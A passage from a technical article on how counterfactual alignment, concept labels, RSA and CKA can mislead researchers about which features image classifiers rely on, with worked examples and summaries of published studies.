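The argument is sound up to its conclusion about the shared feature. With a real decoder, the edit may also change things that the base classifier ignores, but in this example it doesn't. However, correct labels don't show that the classifier responds to what the label names. If the chickens in the photographs always stand on grass and the other pictures show beaches, a grass detector labels every picture correctly.

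Inferring what a classifier detects from its name is an old mistake. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics". In his example, a programmer calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then takes the name as evidence that the program understands. A classifier's name is better justified because it comes from the training labels, but the labels constrain only the outputs. Psychologists have had names for two related errors since the 1920s. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two tests with different names measure different things. Expecting two classifiers to detect different things because they are named "cow" and "chicken" is an example of the jangle fallacy.

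Concept bottleneck models are a good test of how far a concept's name can be trusted. Such a model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the class from that list alone, so its explanations are only as accurate as the names. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a "wings" detector trained on correct labels can still rely on the background if every picture of wings has blue behind them. They also swapped concept detectors between separately trained models of 200 bird species, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring about consistency, but detectors that had all learned the blue background would swap with just as little loss of accuracy, as in the shared-beach case.

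In an example from a real network, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*) masked the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts referred to. The scores for several of those concepts went up, and the model still named the species correctly. This is a single image, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found more generally that concept predictors can rely on features outside the concept's region, even in datasets without any shortcut to learn.

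Sometimes the labels don't reliably identify a feature either. The face classifiers in the previous section learned from CelebA. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of its photographs. The two disagreed on 23 photographs for "male", 286 for "big nose" and 490 for "pointy nose". Labeling by coin toss would produce about 500 disagreements. Even a clearly defined feature can have many wrong labels. The two people disagreed about goatees only 16 times, yet a check of 500 faces that CelebA labels as having a goatee found 57.4% of those labels wrong.

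The two people disagreed about "high cheekbones" on 512 photographs, but when the same face appears twice in CelebA, the dataset's own labels for cheekbones differ in only 343 of 5,068 pairs. The original labellers may have gone by a more visible cue, possibly a smile, since the relative change from "smiling" to "high cheekbones" in the held-out matrix is 0.90. This is a guess, but it fits both results. If it is right, the "high cheekbones" label partly records whether the person is smiling.

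*Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments* (2018) describes a detector trained to imitate a standard measurement as an estimate of an estimate, one step further from what is being measured. Counterfactual alignment adds another step, because we use the downstream classifier to interpret the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues treat a classifier's name as the name of its training target, not of a concept it is assumed to detect. In the example, we would then say that the "cow" classifier shares a feature with the classifier trained on chicken labels, and leave open what that feature is.

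### Crossed cues and false negatives

Suppose the "beach" classifier learned to detect cattle because its training photographs came from a coast where cattle roam the sand. The "cow" classifier learned from photographs of pastures and responds only to the background. With "cow" as the base classifier, the edit adds a beach, which changes the "cow" output but leaves the "beach" output at 0.9. If we make "beach" the base classifier instead, the edit removes the cow, and the "cow" output doesn't change. The score is 0 in both directions.

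Cohen and colleagues call this false negative alignment. The score of 0 correctly describes the pair, because the two classifiers share no feature. An engineer can use it to judge correctly whether changing the background would disturb both classifiers.

The crossed case misleads an auditor who uses the "beach" classifier to check whether the "cow" classifier relies on beaches. The auditor sees that the "beach" output didn't change and concludes that the edit didn't add a beach, so the "cow" classifier doesn't rely on beaches. In fact, the "cow" classifier relies only on beaches. As in the chicken argument, the mistake is to assume from its name that the "beach" classifier responds to beaches. In the shared-beach case, that assumption leads us to report a feature that isn't involved, whereas here it leads us to miss the feature that the "cow" classifier uses.

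A complete mix-up like this is probably rare. It seems much more likely that a detector uses the feature it is named after but gives it little weight. For example, a "beach" classifier might have the formula 0.1 + 0.6c + 0.2s. Adding a beach raises its output from 0.7 to 0.9 while the "cow" output falls by 0.8, so the relative change is −0.25. An auditor would report that the "cow" classifier relies modestly on beaches, although beaches are still the only feature it uses.

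### The same cue with opposite signs

In the opposed pair, the "cow" classifier treats a beach as evidence against a cow, and the "beach" classifier treats it as evidence for a beach. Their score of −1 indicates inverse alignment. They are more similar in feature use than the crossed pair, which scores 0, because they use exactly the same feature and the crossed classifiers share none. Similarity in feature use therefore depends on the score's distance from 0, and the sign shows only the direction.

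The "beach" classifier works as intended here, and the −1 correctly reflects the flaw in the "cow" classifier. But a "seagull" classifier that had learned beaches instead of birds could have the same formula, 0.1 + 0.8s, and would also score −1 against the "cow" classifier, even though both classifiers would be flawed.

A score of −1 can even come from two classifiers that work perfectly. Suppose the base classifier outputs 0.1 + 0.8c and the downstream classifier outputs 0.1 + 0.8s, so the first responds only to cows and the second only to beaches. If the decoder's training images show cows only on grass and empty scenes only at the seaside, it may replace the pasture with a beach whenever it removes a cow. The "cow" output then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the "beach" output rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the relative change is −1 even though the classifiers share no feature.

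Cohen and colleagues measured both signs of one cue on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The base classifiers predicted "waterbird", and the downstream classifiers predicted whether the background was water or land. One base classifier was trained normally, one with GroupDRO, which minimises the error on the combination of bird and background where error is highest, and one with JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples misclassified after the first. The last column gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random waterbird above a random landbird. Guessing would give 0.5.

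| Training | Relative change of "water" | Relative change of "land" | Ranking accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The "water" and "land" columns are nearly mirror images, as we would expect if one output rises whenever the other falls, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The order of the classifiers makes sense because the one with the weakest response to the background is also the most accurate. JTT, which should have reduced reliance on the background, produced a stronger response to it and lower accuracy than ordinary training did.

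The 0.25 that remains after GroupDRO is harder to interpret because the "water" classifier may have learned something about birds. Cohen and colleagues trained the background classifiers on the same dataset, in which waterbirds mostly appear over water. The edits give some reason to suspect this. On a photograph of a mallard, the edit for the GroupDRO classifier shrank the bird's nostrils and brightened its head, and the "water" output still changed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use nostril size, since some seabirds have an enlarged salt gland at the base of the beak. If the "water" classifier also responds to nostrils, part of the 0.25 comes from a shared intended feature of waterbirds and not from leftover bias. They also mention that their decoder had difficulty drawing birds, so I consider this one example weak evidence.

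### When classifiers use both features

Real classifiers usually rely on a mixture. Take a "cow" classifier with the formula 0.5 + 0.4c − 0.4s, which gives equal weight to the animal and the background. Removing the cow or adding a beach lowers its output by only 0.4, so a search that aims for a fall of 0.6 has to do both. The result is an empty beach, and the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Here is what three downstream classifiers make of it:

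| Downstream classifier | What it uses | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6c | the cow | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 − 0.6s | the background | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 + 0.3c − 0.3s | both | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The base classifier alone determines the edit, so the edited photograph is the same in all three rows and doesn't help to distinguish these classifiers.

Two effects can also cancel. Suppose a "holiday photo" classifier responds to animals and beaches, with the formula 0.1 + 0.4c + 0.4s. In the same edit, removing the cow lowers its output by 0.4 and adding the beach raises it by 0.4, so the output stays at 0.5 and the relative change is 0. This classifier shares both features with the base classifier and gives them just as much weight, but it gets the same score as one whose output doesn't depend on the photograph.

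The same ambiguity affects measures of distance between texts. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers for computing the distance between two documents' vectors and labelling it "novelty" or "creativity", which they call "measurement by renaming". Even if one part of the vector held the concept and another held nuisances such as topic, the squared distance would be the sum of the two parts' squared distances, so a total of 1.0 could be 0.9 from the concept and 0.1 from the topic, or the reverse.

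Shared cues can also be redundant. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) tested networks that recognise individual animals in photographs. On one dataset, the network MiewID found the right individual 99.1% of the time from the full image, 98.4% from the animal alone and 73.3% from the shortcut evidence alone, compared with 3.7% for random guessing. On two other datasets, a rival network did much better than MiewID on full images, but kept only part of its lead on the study's counterfactual measure. Shortcut evidence was also strong on those datasets. A better score may mean that a network has learned more about the animals, the scenery, or both.

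Redundancy is a particular problem for tests that change one feature at a time. A classifier with the formula 0.1 + 0.8 · max(c, 1 − s) returns 0.9 if it detects a cow or grass. In a photograph of a cow in a pasture, removing only the cow or replacing only the grass leaves the output at 0.9, so a tester who tried each edit would conclude that the classifier uses neither feature. In a photograph of a cow on a beach, removing the cow lowers the output to 0.1.

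### Cues that matter in few photographs

A cue that matters in only a few photographs may barely affect the average. Let n be 1 for photographs taken at dusk, and suppose the "chicken" classifier is 0.7 − 0.6sn, so it responds to beaches only at dusk. The base is again the "cow" classifier, 0.9 − 0.8s. Adding a beach gives a relative change of 0.75 at dusk and 0 during the day. If 8 of 400 photographs were taken at dusk, the average relative change is 0.015.

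A classifier that responds only slightly to every beach, with a score of 0.7 − 0.012s, has the same average. If individual values usually vary by about 0.2, an average over 400 photographs is uncertain by about 0.01, so 0.015 could easily be noise. On a farm where the camera runs only at dusk, the average would be 0.75.

Statisticians know this problem from plots of a model's average response to one variable. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) showed that such an average curve can hide large differences between cases when variables interact, and proposed drawing a separate curve for each case. For alignment, this would mean plotting the relative change of every photograph before averaging. The same finding suggests that the matrix of averages is a weak guide to which pairs of classifiers to inspect, since a pair with an average of 0.015 would never be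 chosen. Sorting pairs by their most extreme photographs would catch it, but would also pick up erratic values caused by small denominators.

An average near 0 is hard to interpret, as Cohen and colleagues' results for hair colour show. They edited 1,024 CelebA photographs for "blond hair" classifiers and recorded the response of a "male" classifier. For an ordinary classifier, the average was −0.052 and the AUC was 0.91. In a separate experiment with FLAC, a method that discourages a network from representing the sensitive attribute, the average went from −0.081 without the method to −0.051 at its strongest setting, while the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.92. An average of about −0.05 therefore came from an uncorrected classifier in one experiment and a corrected one in the other. The averages may be near 0 because gender matters mostly for blond men, who are rare in CelebA, or because positive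 and negative values cancel, but we can't determine which from the averages alone.

### Cases that share a score

Each row of this table lists situations that the score alone cannot separate:

| Score | Possible situations |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Both classifiers use the cow; both use the beach; the base uses both features and the other classifier uses one or both |
| 0 | The classifiers share no feature; they share two features whose effects cancel; the downstream classifier ignores the photograph |
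| Average near 0 | A weak response to every photograph; a strong response to a few; positive and negative responses that cancel |
| −1 | A flawed classifier and an accurate detector of its cue; two flawed classifiers; two accurate classifiers and an edit that changes both features |

Changing one known feature at a time distinguishes the shared-cow pair from the shared-beach pair. Swapping the base and downstream classifiers doesn't, since both pairs then score 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If we remove only the cow, the shared-cow pair still scores 0.75, but neither output in the shared-beach pair changes, so the ratio becomes 0/0. For the "cow" classifier that uses both features, removing only the cow also distinguishes the three downstream classifiers that had all scored 0.75. The one that uses the cow now scores 1.5, the one that uses the background scores 0, and the one that uses both stays at 0.75.

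## How correlated test images mislead RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are much easier to apply than counterfactual alignment because they require only two classifiers and a set of ordinary photographs, not edited images. But if every cow in the photographs stands on grass and all the remaining photographs show beaches, a classifier that responds to cows and one that responds to grass sort the photographs in the same way, and both measures can give the pair a perfect score.

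### From photographs to a score

Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008 to compare measurements that have no units in common, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) recounts. Brain scans and recordings from single cells are an example. The method has two steps:

1. In each system, compute the distance between the representations of every pair of photographs.
2. Correlate the distances in one system with the distances in the other.

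If d_ij is the distance between photographs i and j in the first system and e_ij is their distance in the second, then

RSA = corr(d_ij, e_ij), taken over all pairs i < j

The researcher chooses the distance measure and the type of correlation, often Spearman's, which uses only the ranks of the distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that the method is convenient mainly because nobody has to match individual neurons between the two systems.

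Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, starts from similarities instead of distances. Let X and Y be the two networks' representation matrices, with one row per photograph, after we subtract the mean from each column. The dot products between the rows of X form a matrix K = XXᵀ, and those between the rows of Y form L = YYᵀ. Then

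CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all entries of the matrices. The result lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying all of a network's activations by a constant doesn't change it.

To see both measures at work, take two classifiers with one hidden neuron each. The shape neuron is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle. The colour neuron is +1 for red and −1 for blue. We test them on one red triangle, one blue triangle, one red circle and one blue circle, which make six pairs:

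| Pair | Squared distance, shape | Squared distance, colour | Dot product, shape | Dot product, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, blue triangle | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Red triangle, red circle | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Red triangle, blue circle | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue triangle, red circle | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue triangle, blue circle | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

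For CKA, we multiply the last two columns. Four pairs give −1 and two give +1, a total of −2. Each pair appears twice in the matrices, which makes −4, and the four diagonal entries, where a picture is paired with itself, add 4. The sum, and therefore CKA, is 0 because shape and colour vary independently in these four pictures.

The RSA score, the correlation between the two distance columns, is −0.5. It is negative because there is only one picture of each kind, so any two pictures with the same shape must differ in colour. With 1,000 pictures spread evenly over the four kinds, the score is about 0.

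Some researchers skip the correlation and take the cosine of the raw distances, which gives 0.5 for the same four pictures. Williams (2025) explains the discrepancy in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* by showing that the cosine version of RSA exactly equals linear CKA if we first subtract the row and column means from the matrices of squared distances. Without that step, scores start well above zero, and for three points in a plane they can't fall below 1/3. So a score of 0.5 may mean half-way agreement or no agreement, depending on the variant.

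### When shape predicts colour

Now suppose that the test set is balanced, with as many triangles as circles and as many red pictures as blue ones, but that the two neurons agree on a share *p* of the pictures. Each network has only one column, so the formula for CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the columns:

CKA = (Σ x_i y_i)² / (Σ x_i² · Σ y_i²)

The product x_i y_i is +1 where the neurons agree and −1 where they disagree. With n pictures, the sum in the numerator is np − n(1 − p), or n(2p − 1), and each sum in the denominator is n. Therefore

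CKA = (2p − 1)²

With nine red triangles, one blue triangle, one red circle and nine blue circles, the neurons agree on 18 of 20 pictures and disagree on 2. The sum is 18 − 2 = 16, and CKA is 256/400, or 0.64.

| Share of pictures on which the neurons agree | CKA | Cosine of raw squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
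| 0 | 1 | 1 |

On large test sets, RSA with an ordinary correlation gives nearly the same values as CKA. Every row uses the same classifiers, which share no features, and only the test images change. Collecting more images from the same source doesn't help, because the score is 0.64 for both 20 images and 20 million if the pairing holds in 90% of them.

Having too few images is a separate problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the usual CKA formula gives high scores even to random matrices when there are few images and many neurons. For two matrices of independent random noise, each with n images and d neurons, the score is roughly d/(d + n). With 900 neurons, that is about 0.9 for 100 images and 0.1 for 8,100. This bias can be mistaken for a real trend. Several studies had reported that AI models become more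 alike as they grow, but according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, this trend largely disappears from CKA after a correction for the models' width and depth. After the correction, larger models still matched more closely in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours.

### Reversed signs

In the last row of the table, the two neurons disagree on every picture and CKA is 1. The test set then contains only blue triangles and red circles, so the colour neuron is always the negative of the shape neuron. For any representation X,

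(−X)(−X)ᵀ = XXᵀ

so CKA(X, −X) = 1. RSA has the same property because flipping every sign leaves all distances unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that ignores rotations and reflections of the representation, because the order and orientation of a network's hidden neurons are largely accidents of training. A measure that ignores every invertible linear change would be worse. They proved that such a measure generally gives the same score whatever the representation contains if the network has at least as many neurons as there are photographs. Ignoring reflections seems a sensible compromise for hidden layers, where the next layer can undo a flipped sign, but it is a problem if we want to know whether a beach counts for or against a label.

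The four pairs from the previous section show what this costs. Here each classifier's output serves as a representation with a single column:

| Pair | Relative change | CKA on cows on grass and empty beaches | CKA on all four combinations equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cow | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared beach | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposed | −1 | 1 | 1 |

On the first test set, all four pairs score 1. Balancing the test set lowers the score of the crossed pair, in which the "cow" classifier responds to the background and the "beach" classifier responds to cows. But the opposed pair still scores 1, and so do both shared pairs, because CKA doesn't depend on what the shared feature is.

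### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem in trained networks and in brain data. They report four studies in the May 2023 version.

The first uses points in a plane and two known functions. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them:

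κ₁(x_i, x_j) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. This is called a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. In the other system, similarity depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin:

κ₂(x_i, x_j) = x_i · x_j / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

which is the cosine kernel. Dujmović and colleagues drew 100 points in two clusters. In dataset A, which stands for birds and bicycles, the clusters are centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1). In dataset B, which stands for dogs and aeroplanes, they are centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8).

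The centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets. The cosine between them is 0.25 in dataset A and exactly 1 in dataset B, where they lie on the same line through the origin. The first system therefore separates the clusters in both datasets, but the second separates them only in A. The two systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly on A and weakly on B.

Dujmović and colleagues call the high score on dataset A a mimic effect, because two different systems have the same geometry. They call the change in score from dataset A to dataset B a modulation effect, because the score depends on the test inputs while the systems stay the same. In the shape and colour example, the score of 1 at *p* = 1 is a mimic effect, and the fall to 0 at *p* = 0.5 is a modulation effect.

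A mimic effect can require both that two features predict the label and that their distances match, so that classes far apart in one feature are far apart in the other. Dujmović and colleagues call such features second-order confounds. They give the example of a set of objects in which those with similar surfaces also have similar shapes, such as light bulbs and glossy balloons. A system that responds only to gloss and one that responds only to shape would then have very similar geometries.

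With only two classes, every feature that predicts the label is a second-order confound at the class level, because there is only one distance between classes to match. Ten classes have 45 pairwise distances, and it is much less obvious that two unrelated features would match on all of them.

### One pixel per class

The second study created such a match on purpose. Dujmović and colleagues took VGG-16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed the typical distance between each pair of classes from the activations of the network's last convolutional layer. They then made altered copies of CIFAR-10 in which the position of a single pixel indicated the class. For example, every aeroplane image had the pixel in one place and every ship image had it in another.

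An algorithm chose the ten locations in one of three ways. In the "positive" condition, the distances between the pixels on the canvas correlated above 0.9 with the first network's distances between classes. In the other two conditions, this correlation was near zero or negative. Dujmović and colleagues trained new networks on the altered pictures, using ten placements for each condition.

The original network ignored the pixels and was equally accurate with and without them. The new networks classified perfectly when the pixel was there and fell almost to guessing when it wasn't. So the original network and the new ones relied on different cues:

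| Pixel placement | RSA score with the original network, pixels present | Same score, pixels absent |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original network's geometry | near the ceiling | low |
| Unrelated to it | much lower | low |
| Reverses it | much lower | low |

The ceiling is the score we would expect between two normally trained networks, so a network that classified by one pixel scored about as similar to a normal network as a second normal network would have.

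The new networks had also started from ImageNet training, so they might have kept ordinary visual features in their last convolutional layer and relied on the pixel only afterwards. Dujmović and colleagues argue convincingly that the scores would then have been high for all three placements. However, their choice of test pictures probably made the effect stronger. They used only the five pictures per class whose activations were closest to the class average, because CIFAR-10 pictures of the same class vary so much. This emphasises the distances between classes, which the pixels imitated.

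### Monkeys, people and hierarchies of categories

In the third study, Dujmović and colleagues used brain recordings from two macaques as the reference. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, and were made while the monkeys looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories, such as faces, boats and tables. The cue was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because the networks had trouble learning from a single pixel with so few pictures. The networks that relied on the patch started from random weights, so ImageNet features couldn't explain the outcome.

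When the positions of the patches matched the geometry of the monkeys' responses, these networks scored as similar to the monkey brain as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures. When the positions didn't match, or the patches were missing, the scores were significantly lower. The monkeys had seen only the original pictures, so they can't have responded to the patches. The networks scored high because the arrangement of the patches imitated the monkeys' responses to the original pictures.

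In both studies, the experimenters fitted the cue to the answer, so such cues may be possible without occurring in practice. To address this, the experimenters in the fourth study placed the pixels without looking at any brain data.

Dujmović and colleagues used 910 pictures of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects. They placed pixels in the pictures so that those for animate things were close to each other and far from those for inanimate things. Within the animate group, the pixels for faces were also close together. Networks trained on five such arrangements matched human brain responses as well as networks trained on the natural pictures did. Networks trained with randomly positioned pixels scored significantly lower.

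Real features probably follow category hierarchies too. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble ships, in colour and texture as well as shape. A network that uses only texture could therefore have a representational geometry much like that of a person who relies on shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are "not just possible but also probable". The fourth study makes this plausible but doesn't measure how probable they are. As they acknowledge, none of their results establish that such a confound produced any published score, and finding one in natural photographs would be difficult.

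Ordinary data support the modulation effect more directly. Dujmović and colleagues cite earlier work in which the similarity between networks and human brains depended on the pictures used. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, make the same point about comparisons between networks. Researchers usually measure similarity on one dataset at a time, and the result may not hold for another.

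### Dogs and cars

Nobody needs to plant a pixel for classes to dominate a score. Suppose that two networks look at pictures of dogs and cars. Each has one neuron that is +a for dogs and −a for cars. The first network has a second neuron that is +1 or −1 depending on the pose, and the second network has one that is +1 or −1 depending on the background. If class, pose and background all vary independently,

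CKA = a⁴ / (a⁴ + 1)

CKA is 0.5 when a is 1. It rises to 0.94 when a is 2, which makes the gap between dogs and cars twice as wide as the gap between poses, and to 0.99 when a is 3. The score depends on the fourth power of a because dot products grow with the square of the activations and CKA multiplies two of them. If we remove the cars, the first neuron has the same value for every picture, and subtracting the mean sets it to zero. One network then varies only with pose and the other only with background, so CKA falls to 0.

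The 2026 workshop paper *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that, in real networks, CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual pictures, and that the categories dominate whenever the test set contains many of them. Its evidence comes from a contest by Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment. One task was to find 1,000 photographs on which a collection of vision models disagreed as much as possible. The score was 1 minus the average CKA between pairs of models.

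The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, started with 6,250 ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds and 7 related wild species, then searched for the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA among 25 models. The chosen photographs gave an average CKA of 0.446 among the contest's own set of about 141 models. Both the restriction to dogs and the search lowered this number, so it doesn't show how much random dog pictures would have lowered CKA.

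The other task was to find the 20 models that were most alike on a fixed set of pictures. In the winning entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, an unrestricted search selected small convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than the vision transformers the paper had predicted would be most similar. Their average CKA was 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the contest's baseline. In the entry's preliminary tests, transformer-only sets scored 0.49 and 0.39, while the small networks scored 0.68 and 0.65.

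*Dogs aren't Cars* attributes this to capacity. Small networks have little room for anything beyond what the task requires, so they all learn the same categories and little else. This would explain the result, but the contest didn't test it. A direct test would compare large and small versions of the same design, with everything else equal.

Class structure is a problem when studying spurious features because any accurate classifier separates the classes, whichever cue it uses. Suppose two cow classifiers are each right on 95% of a balanced test set, with errors that are independent and equally common in both classes. They agree on 90.5% of the pictures. If we represent each picture by a classifier's prediction, +1 or −1, the two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.81 and a CKA of 0.81², or about 0.66, even though one classifier may have learned to detect cows and the other grass.

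Using a single class, as the winning entry recommends for future comparisons, removes this part of the score but not confounds within the class. If the huskies in the photographs stand in snow and the greyhounds on racetracks, a network that responds to breed and one that responds to the ground will still score as similar.

### Low scores for networks that do the same thing

CKA can also be low when two classifiers use the same feature. Suppose the first has only a shape neuron, and the second has the same neuron plus 99 others with equal variance that are independent of shape and of each other. The second classifier's last layer gives those 99 neurons zero weight, so the two classifiers have identical outputs. On a large test set, their CKA is 1/√100, or 0.1.

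A single test image can sharply lower CKA without changing either classifier's outputs. Suppose two classifiers have a CKA of 1 on 100 images, half triangles and half circles, and the second then gains a neuron that is 0 for 99 of them and 30 for the last, perhaps because that image has a watermark. If the last layer gives this neuron no weight, the outputs stay the same, but CKA falls to 0.12. RSA with Spearman's correlation is still about 0.95, because the unusual image appears in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs and ranking discards how extreme its distances are.

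Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They take a representation, copy it and move some of the points in the copy by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between original and copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average squared length of all points] · √D

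where ρ is the share of points that stay put and D is the effective number of dimensions. The result also holds if only one point moves, in which case the single point takes the place of the unmoved ones. For the watermark example, the limit is 1/99, or about 0.01.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, moving the representations of a whole class made CKA between the original and altered representations fall quickly towards 0. The move didn't cross the boundaries between classes, so the same linear classifier could classify both the original and the altered points with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image out of thousands had a similar effect, although it had to be moved much further.

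CKA is also easy to manipulate in training. Davari and colleagues retrained a network with 85.9% accuracy to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make all the layers look alike (85.5% accuracy) or all look different (85.4%). They also produced tables of scores in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In a network whose layers they had made to look alike, training had pushed part of one class away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

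A high CKA score between early layers may also be weak evidence of what either network has learned. In these layers, a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one, although their filters looked completely different.

Davari and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon CKA, and note that many applications may never involve such shifts. They are most concerned about models whose training history is unknown, such as those downloaded from the internet. But a low score can arise without manipulation. When Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift at random among solutions with the same outputs, the RSA scores between these solutions fluctuated unpredictably. The scores became stable only under an additional constraint, such as keeping the weights small.

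### The case for RSA and CKA

A score of 1 is correct here, because the shape and colour neurons arrange red triangles and blue circles identically. Dujmović and colleagues say their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry.

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, explain that a linear decoder, such as a probe, reads a representation along one direction, while the full distance matrix captures what any such decoder could read if noise is equal in all directions. According to *Use and usability* (2026), RSA tests whether two systems hold similar information in a similar and usable format, not whether either system uses it. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, and showed that it can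 do so where earlier measures failed.

Holism, the philosophical position that a representation's meaning depends only on its relations to other representations in the same system, would make the inference valid by definition. Two systems with the same distances would then represent the world in the same way, whatever features they respond to. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the modulation effect should bother even a holist, since the same two systems would have matching representations on one set of test images and different ones on another. Holism also doesn't help predict whether a classifier will fail on images of beach scenes.

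Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a more ambitious defence. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without wasting neurons, and a linear map connects their representations at two neighbouring layers, then their individual neurons must match. They also prove that a match at the last layer implies a match at the earlier ones. They conclude that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks, because the few solutions that exist are all alike.

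This may well hold for networks that must recognise thousands of objects in every setting, but it is less reassuring for spurious features. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many neurons a layer needs to solve it, and a shortcut reduces that number. Their definition of a match also covers only the inputs that belong to the task. If the task contains only red triangles and blue circles, the shape neuron and the colour neuron match perfectly, because the definition doesn't require them to match on blue triangles.

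A more practical response is to choose better test images. A researcher who suspects that a network uses shape or colour can build a distance matrix for each feature and compare the network with both. On a large test set with *p* = 0.9, the shape classifier scores 1 against the shape matrix and 0.64 against the colour matrix, so the comparison identifies the right feature even though the two are correlated. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this use of RSA, in which each matrix represents a specific hypothesis. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they call for experiments that manipulate images to remove the confounds. Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark, which uses planted shortcuts, builds on the same idea, as do methods that correct for similarity already present in the inputs.

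All of this works only for features that somebody has thought of. For unknown confounds, Dujmović and colleagues suggest, among other precautions, testing on more varied datasets and combining RSA with other measures, including CKA. Using more varied datasets seems much more useful, because centred RSA and linear CKA can be the same quantity, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. But if 1,000 pictures all pair red with triangles and blue with circles, swapping the colours in 50 pictures of each shape lowers CKA from 1 to 0.64, and swapping them in 250 of each lowers it to 0.

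## Why classifiers adopt the same cue and represent some cues more strongly

In the examples so far, we chose which feature each classifier used. In a real classifier, this depends on training, and classifiers that different people train on similar data often use the same feature, even when several would work. How much this feature contributes to RSA or CKA depends mostly on how much of the representation's variance it accounts for, which can be very different from how much it affects the output.

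### Easy features and reliable ones

In the experiment from the first section, where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, probes recovered colour better. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen found that probes recovered shape better than texture. The order was the same in two network designs. It was also the same in untrained networks, since random layers preserve some features better than others. A probe could read colour perfectly in both untrained designs, so networks that start from different random weights all begin with colour easier to recover. Training sometimes made the less recoverable feature harder to recover than it had been at the start, although it predicted every label.

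Networks can also rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on parity (whether a count is odd or even), which matched the label 90% of the time. The networks already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time.

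Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices by treating learning as compression. The best rule is the one that minimises

bits to describe the rule + bits to correct its mistakes on the training labels

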